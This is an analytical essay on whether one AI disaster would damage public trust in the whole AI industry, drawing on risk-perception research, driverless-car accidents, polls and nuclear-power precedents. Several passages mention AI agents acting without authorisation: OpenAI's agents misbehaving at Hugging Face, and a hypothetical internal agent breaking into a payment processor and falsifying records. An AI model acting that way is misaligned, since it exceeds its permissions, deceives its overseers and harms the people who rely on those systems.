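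If a criminal had started the attack with a downloaded open-weight model, the engineers would have no developer to call at 3 p.m. who could stop it. They could block the traffic and repair the servers, and the police could look for the attacker's computers, but the attacker could start again from another machine with the same model files.

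## Would one disaster taint the whole AI industry?

If one company's model caused a disaster, that company would almost certainly suffer, but CNAS expects the public to turn against AI as a whole. An unnamed executive cited by Stuart Russell expects a disaster to produce safety rules that nothing else could. Driverless cars are the closest test of both predictions so far. Two companies had notorious accidents and later left the business, a third kept growing, and governments changed their rules relatively little.

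### Why some accidents cause more alarm than others

In *Perception of Risk*, his 1987 article on the public's dread of nuclear power and other hazards, Paul Slovic also explained why an accident's death toll is a poor guide to the public's reaction. A train crash that kills many passengers causes little alarm beyond the crash itself, because people understand trains and know they occasionally crash. But a small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory can frighten a whole country, because people take it as a signal that the experts have lost control and worse may follow.

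His evidence came from surveys in which people judged how much accidents involving various hazards would serve as warnings to society. They saw the strongest warnings in accidents involving hazards that they dreaded and thought were poorly understood.

Some AI accidents would seem familiar, while others would seem strange. A driverless car hitting someone would resemble an ordinary car crash, and a day-long failure of a bank's systems would resemble many earlier ones. An agent that broke into a payment company without orders and then falsified its records would be far stranger, especially if its developer couldn't explain why. By Slovic's reasoning, it could frighten people more than a more damaging failure with an ordinary cause. OpenAI's agents did something nearly as strange at Hugging Face and caused limited alarm, but nobody had been hurt.

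Experiments suggest that people judge AI systems as a group. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), about 720 Americans read a story about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person. In one version, the assistant followed normal procedure. In the other, it deliberately installed malicious software to create an excuse for late work, and many of its colleagues were scolded for poor performance. Participants then rated how likely such assistants in general were to behave immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating for chatbots was 2.74 after the harmless story and 3.93 after the harmful one. This increase of about 1.2 points was roughly three-fifths as large as the 1.9-point increase for the chatbot in the story.

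Opinions of human assistants as a group fell too, and the difference from chatbots was not statistically significant. But in a second experiment, with 684 people, the researchers named the assistant Ezal and asked about all AIs and all humans. Participants thought worse of AIs in general when Ezal was a bad AI, but not of humans in general when Ezal was a bad human.

An AI's plain mistakes also seem to damage the reputation of other AI systems. Manoli and colleagues describe 13 earlier experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which an AI's wrong decision about welfare benefits lowered opinions of other AI systems more than an official's error lowered opinions of other officials. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites a "one bad apple" effect, in which people who had used one poor algorithm became less willing to use unrelated ones.

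These results partly support CNAS's first premise. Manoli and colleagues measured opinions minutes after people read an invented story, and they asked about AIs rather than AI companies. Someone can also think worse of chatbots in general and still use one at work every day.

### When rivals suffer and when they gain

Reputational spillover is the damage one firm's accident does to other firms' reputations. The accident can also help those firms, because customers who leave the firm at fault may switch to them.

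*The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (Bosch, Eckard and Singal, 1998) examined airlines' share prices after a crash. Rivals that flew many of the same routes as the airline that crashed tended to gain, because passengers could switch to them. Airlines with little overlap tended to lose, presumably because investors expected some people to fly less.

*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one American chemical firm did more harm to other firms' share prices after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people, than before it. The industry responded with a common safety programme, Responsible Care, and this effect shrank. Nuclear utilities set up their inspection body, INPO, out of the same worry that one careless company could harm the others, but AI companies have nothing as demanding as INPO.

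Roehm and Tybout tested how consumers react to scandals in *When Will a Brand Scandal Spill Over, and How Should Competitors Respond?* (2006). A scandal spread to competitors more easily if the brand was typical of its kind of product. A competitor could help itself by denying that it had the same problem if the scandal had already spread to it, but otherwise a denial backfired because it gave people a suspicion they hadn't had.

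Many customers can switch AI models in an afternoon, much as travelers can switch between airlines on the same route, so a disaster at one company should help its rivals. But the companies train their models in similar ways, and a trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on another's. ChatGPT is also the product many people think of when they hear "AI", so Roehm and Tybout's finding implies that the damage from a disaster at OpenAI would spread further than the damage from one at a smaller firm.

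A company that causes a disaster may spread the blame to its rivals. In June, Anthropic called its models' flaws common to the industry, and OpenAI did much the same in September when it disclosed its agents' misbehaviour. Both statements may be accurate, but they also make each company look less unusual.

### When a disaster changes the law

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible disaster that puts a problem on the political agenda. Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, and found that most of them changed which issues dominated a field of policy. They could also prompt interest groups to act, with some trying to widen the argument and others trying to contain it.

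Public attention after a disaster doesn't guarantee a new law. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and looks at failures to pass laws as well as successes. Much depends on who is already organised around the problem and whether they have a proposal ready.

Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the mid-1970s without settling on a law. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. In August 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which made shipowners more liable for spills and gradually banned single-hull tankers from American waters, but companies kept shipping oil.

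AI already has organised campaigners, worried officials and draft laws, so people are ready to use a disaster to push for regulation. Some AI companies are also rehearsing how they would respond to a public revolt, and they want to shape whatever Congress writes afterwards. A company at fault would have good reason to blame the event on one faulty product or one criminal.

### Driverless cars after two accidents

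On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. The employee who was supposed to take over was looking at a phone. The board also criticised Uber's safety culture.

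Public fear of self-driving cars rose after the Uber crash. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reports that in surveys by the American Automobile Association (AAA), the share of US drivers too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car had fallen from 78% in early 2017 to 63% that December. In the next survey, it was 73%. A Tesla driver had also died in a crash that March (Insurance Journal, 2018), so the Uber crash can't explain the whole ten-point rise. A year later, the figure was still 71%. Yet Honda and SoftBank's Vision Fund had invested a combined $5bn in General Motors' driverless-car company, Cruise, in the meantime (Insurance Journal, 2019).

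Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests but let other companies continue. In December 2018 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, began selling rides in the Phoenix suburbs, including Tempe. Uber resumed limited testing that month and handed its driverless unit to the company Aurora two years later.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe and that Cruise had misrepresented what happened. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide. It recalled 950 cars, its chief executive resigned in November, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff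 in December.

General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10bn. It cited the time and money needed to expand, as well as growing competition. Cruise had lost its permits and more than a year because of the accident, but GM might have pulled out anyway. Argo AI, a driverless-car company backed by Ford and Volkswagen, had closed in October 2022 without any comparable accident.

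Waymo kept its permits. In May 2024 it provided about 50,000 paid rides a week across all its cities. In September 2026, its busiest month yet in California, it provided 1,528,823 rides in that state alone, or about 357,000 a week, but nearly half the miles it drives there carry no passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The public can use the service in 14 cities, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*.

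Most people never stopped being afraid of self-driving cars. The share of drivers who told AAA they were afraid fell to 55% in 2022 but jumped to 68% the next year, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. That jump came several months before Cruise's accident and was larger than the jump after the Tempe crash. In a later AAA survey, described in Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, 6 in 10 drivers were still afraid and only 13% would trust such a car. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents surveyed that spring had recently used a driverless taxi.

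Waymo could grow despite public fear because it needs only a minority of willing riders and permission from regulators. A poll showing that most people fear AI would therefore be weak evidence about whether AI companies could keep selling it.

Governments did tighten some rules. California passed a law in 2024 that, starting in July 2026, lets the police send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. Congress had been considering a national law on driverless cars when Herzberg died, but it did not pass one after either accident.

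### Would people tell AI models apart?

Several things kept the Uber and Cruise accidents from damaging other self-driving car companies. The companies' cars were easy to tell apart, and each company had its own permit, which an official could suspend without affecting the others. Cruise had also misled its regulator, which nobody could blame on Waymo. Each accident had only one victim, in a country where human drivers kill roughly 40,000 people a year.

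General-purpose models have less of this protection. A bank may use several models, and its customers may not know which one runs its help desk. No regulator licenses each model, so nobody can suspend one company's permit and declare the rest safe. Headlines can mislead too, as some did about Anthropic after the South Korean bank breaches.

Thousands of organisations can also be using the same model at once. If a flawed update reached all of them, the failures would look like a failure of AI in general until somebody identified the common supplier. That impression would be correct if several companies' models had the same flaw.

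Even so, the reaction to the Hugging Face hack suggests that people blame individual companies when they know the culprit. The history of driverless cars doesn't show how people would react to a disaster if the culprit were unknown for weeks, or if the most familiar company were at fault. Neither Uber nor Cruise was as familiar a name in driverless cars as ChatGPT is in chatbots.

### What the public already thinks

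Americans were uneasy about AI before any disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults, taken from 24 to 28 September, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that another 27% called the pace "about right" and 8% "too slow".

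Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports the results of a similar question asked in February. 63% of respondents said AI was advancing "too quickly", 19% said "at about the right pace", 2% said "too slowly" and 16% were "not sure".

The share of Americans who thought AI was advancing too quickly barely changed between the two polls, even though the Hugging Face hack became news in that time. The comparison is rough because AP-NORC did not report a "not sure" group. Excluding that group from Pew's figures would raise "too quickly" to 75%, so concern would appear to have fallen between February and September, though unsure people probably lean towards "about right" when pressed. Neither comparison shows that the summer's alarming incidents turned the public against AI. Between the two polls, YouGov (2026) found that majorities of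 Democrats, independents and Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, and had put the overall figure at 71% in early May.

People who worry about AI also tend to want rules for it. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who saw AI as a high risk agreed more strongly, but trust in technology firms made no significant difference. If that pattern holds after a disaster, a frightening accident would increase demand for regulation more than a scandal that only made a company look dishonest. But the survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show how anyone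 would change their mind.

CNAS's argument holds only if fear of AI leads people to reject it. People already use AI heavily despite their low opinion of it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that more adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society than a positive one, yet roughly one in four used chatbots every day.

### AI beside nuclear power

| | Nuclear power | AI in late 2026 | What it means for AI after a disaster |
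|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Households share a grid and rarely choose reactors | About a quarter of US adults use chatbots daily | Users would resist losing it |
| Substitutes | Coal, gas or no new plant | Another company's model; few for AI as a whole | Worse for the guilty firm, better for its rivals |
| Investment | Billions per plant before it sells anything | Billions per data centre, but products already on sale | Existing services would survive more easily than expansion |
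| National rivalry | Strongest over weapons, which accidents at power plants hardly affected | The US president fears that slowing down would help China | A national halt is less likely |
| Ease of halting | Governments can refuse permits for each plant | A company can stop a model it hosts; nobody can recall a downloaded one | A complete halt is impossible, a partial one easy |
| Clarity of blame | The plant and its operator are obvious | The model or its user may stay unknown for months | Suspicion could spread before the facts are known |

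The first two rows explain most of the difference. Households couldn't tell which power station supplied their electricity, so few had any reason to defend reactors in particular. But people who write, study or program with AI every day would notice within hours if it were gone. A politician who proposed taking it away would have to persuade them as well as the people who are afraid of it.

AI most resembles nuclear power in its data centres. These need land, a lot of electricity and usually local permission. They cost a great deal before they earn anything, and people living nearby get few of the benefits. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres had become prominent in major races before the November elections. After a disaster, a state that would never ban chatbots could still refuse permits for new data centres. Existing services would continue, as existing reactors did after Three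 Mile Island, but companies would run short of computing power for the larger models they planned.

Rivalry with China makes it less likely that one disaster would taint the whole AI industry. A government can let a rival have more reactors without much fear of defeat, but Trump has argued that China would gain an advantage if American companies slowed down. The public seems less worried about China than he is, so the rivalry may protect AI more in Washington than at county planning meetings.

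The effect of unclear blame is harder to judge. After a reactor accident, people know within hours where it happened and who ran the plant, so other operators can point to differences in design. A cyberattack can leave every company under suspicion at first, but it can also become old news before investigators name anyone, as happened with several of the break-ins of 2026.

### Two outages that cost the same

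Suppose two outages each stop card payments across a large state for three days and cost $2bn. In one, an AI company's internal agent breaks into a payment processor without being told to. In the other, a criminal breaks in using an open-weight model downloaded a year earlier.

In the agent's case, the processor traces the traffic to the company within days. Experiments summarised by Manoli and colleagues suggest that when an AI causes harm, people tend to look beyond it for a human to hold responsible, such as its creator. The company's chief executive would be easy to find. Shops and banks sue the company, and Congress summons its leaders. The kill-switch bill, or a successor, gains supporters, as do rules for agents that companies run internally. Rivals announce that their own agents are under better control. According to Roehm and Tybout's finding, this helps the rivals only if customers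 already suspect them.

In the criminal's case, there is a human culprit from the start, who acted intentionally. If the police make an arrest, that person gets most of the blame. If they don't, people blame the processor's weak security, the developer that published the model and, if the model is Chinese, China. Banks buy better defences, many of which use AI. Politicians propose limits on publishing the weights of powerful models, which would not affect copies already in circulation.

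The agent's outage might not do more damage to the rest of the industry, as an example with invented figures shows. Five AI companies each have annual sales of $20bn. After the outage, the company at fault loses 30% of its sales, or $6bn, of which $4bn goes to the other four. The news also frightens 3% of the four rivals' customers into giving up AI, which costs the rivals $2.4bn in sales. The rivals still gain $1.6bn overall, or $400m each. They would break even if 5% of their customers left.

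If the criminal's outage frightens away the same 3%, each of the five companies loses 3% of its sales, or $600m. None of them is at fault, so no customers leave one for another. An innocent company does worse when there is no guilty competitor to take customers from.

The result depends on the two outages being equally frightening. Slovic's work gives reason to doubt that, because a runaway agent is less familiar than a criminal. The agent's outage would have to scare away 8% of the rivals' customers, instead of 3%, to hurt the rivals as much as the criminal's outage does. The companies might also recover some of their losses from the criminal's outage by selling defensive AI.

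### Lasting damage, stricter rules or little change

One reason to expect lasting damage is that AI polls worse than nuclear power did in the early 1970s, as CNAS pointed out in Just Security. Another is that the experiments show people extend one system's misconduct to the others, and the companies do share methods and weaknesses. Western reactor builders could truthfully say after Chernobyl that their reactors were different, but no AI company could say the same of its models if investigators traced a deadly failure to a flaw in every leading model. Local refusals of data centres could then hold back AI's growth, as missing permits held back nuclear power's.

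The driverless car accidents are weak evidence of how people would react to a deadlier disaster, because neither had more than one victim. People might react very differently to an engineered pandemic that killed thousands, or to a second disaster that happened before they had forgotten the first. But a single outage with a known culprit seems unlikely to do lasting damage to the whole industry, given that fear of driverless cars has stayed high for most of a decade without stopping Waymo.

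There are better precedents for stricter rules with continued growth. Oil tankers got double hulls, and aviation became safer after its crashes while more people flew. The conditions that preceded the Oil Pollution Act also exist for AI, including draft laws and a public that wants the government to act. According to Ortutay and Sanders, even leaders of the companies building frontier models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. If the blackout that industry insiders predict happened and one company was clearly responsible, the most likely result would be stricter rules for an industry that keeps growing.

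A disaster would prove Russell's executive only partly right, because lawmakers usually write rules for the disaster they have just had. The Exxon Valdez spill led to stronger tankers but changed little about offshore drilling, and in 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig spilled far more oil. After a banking outage, Congress might require companies to monitor their internal agents and be able to switch them off. Those rules would help if a more capable agent later escaped, but they wouldn't screen orders for synthetic DNA, and they might not stop a company from training a system that nobody knew how to control.

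An AI disaster might change little, because public support for action does not always lead to a law. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. About nine in ten Americans then supported background checks for all gun buyers, but a bill to extend the checks got 54 votes in the Senate the following April, six short of the 60 it needed. The kill-switch bill has almost as much support from voters, but it would face a wealthy industry and a president wary of regulation.

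Neither party has a clear lead in voters' trust on AI. In an AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats to handle it better, 21% trusted the Republicans, and 39% thought neither could do a good job. A disaster is most likely to change little if its cause stays in dispute for months, as it has since the Minab strike, or if a criminal used a model that no American company made. Banks and power companies would then spend more on security, and Congress could hold hearings without deciding anything about AI.
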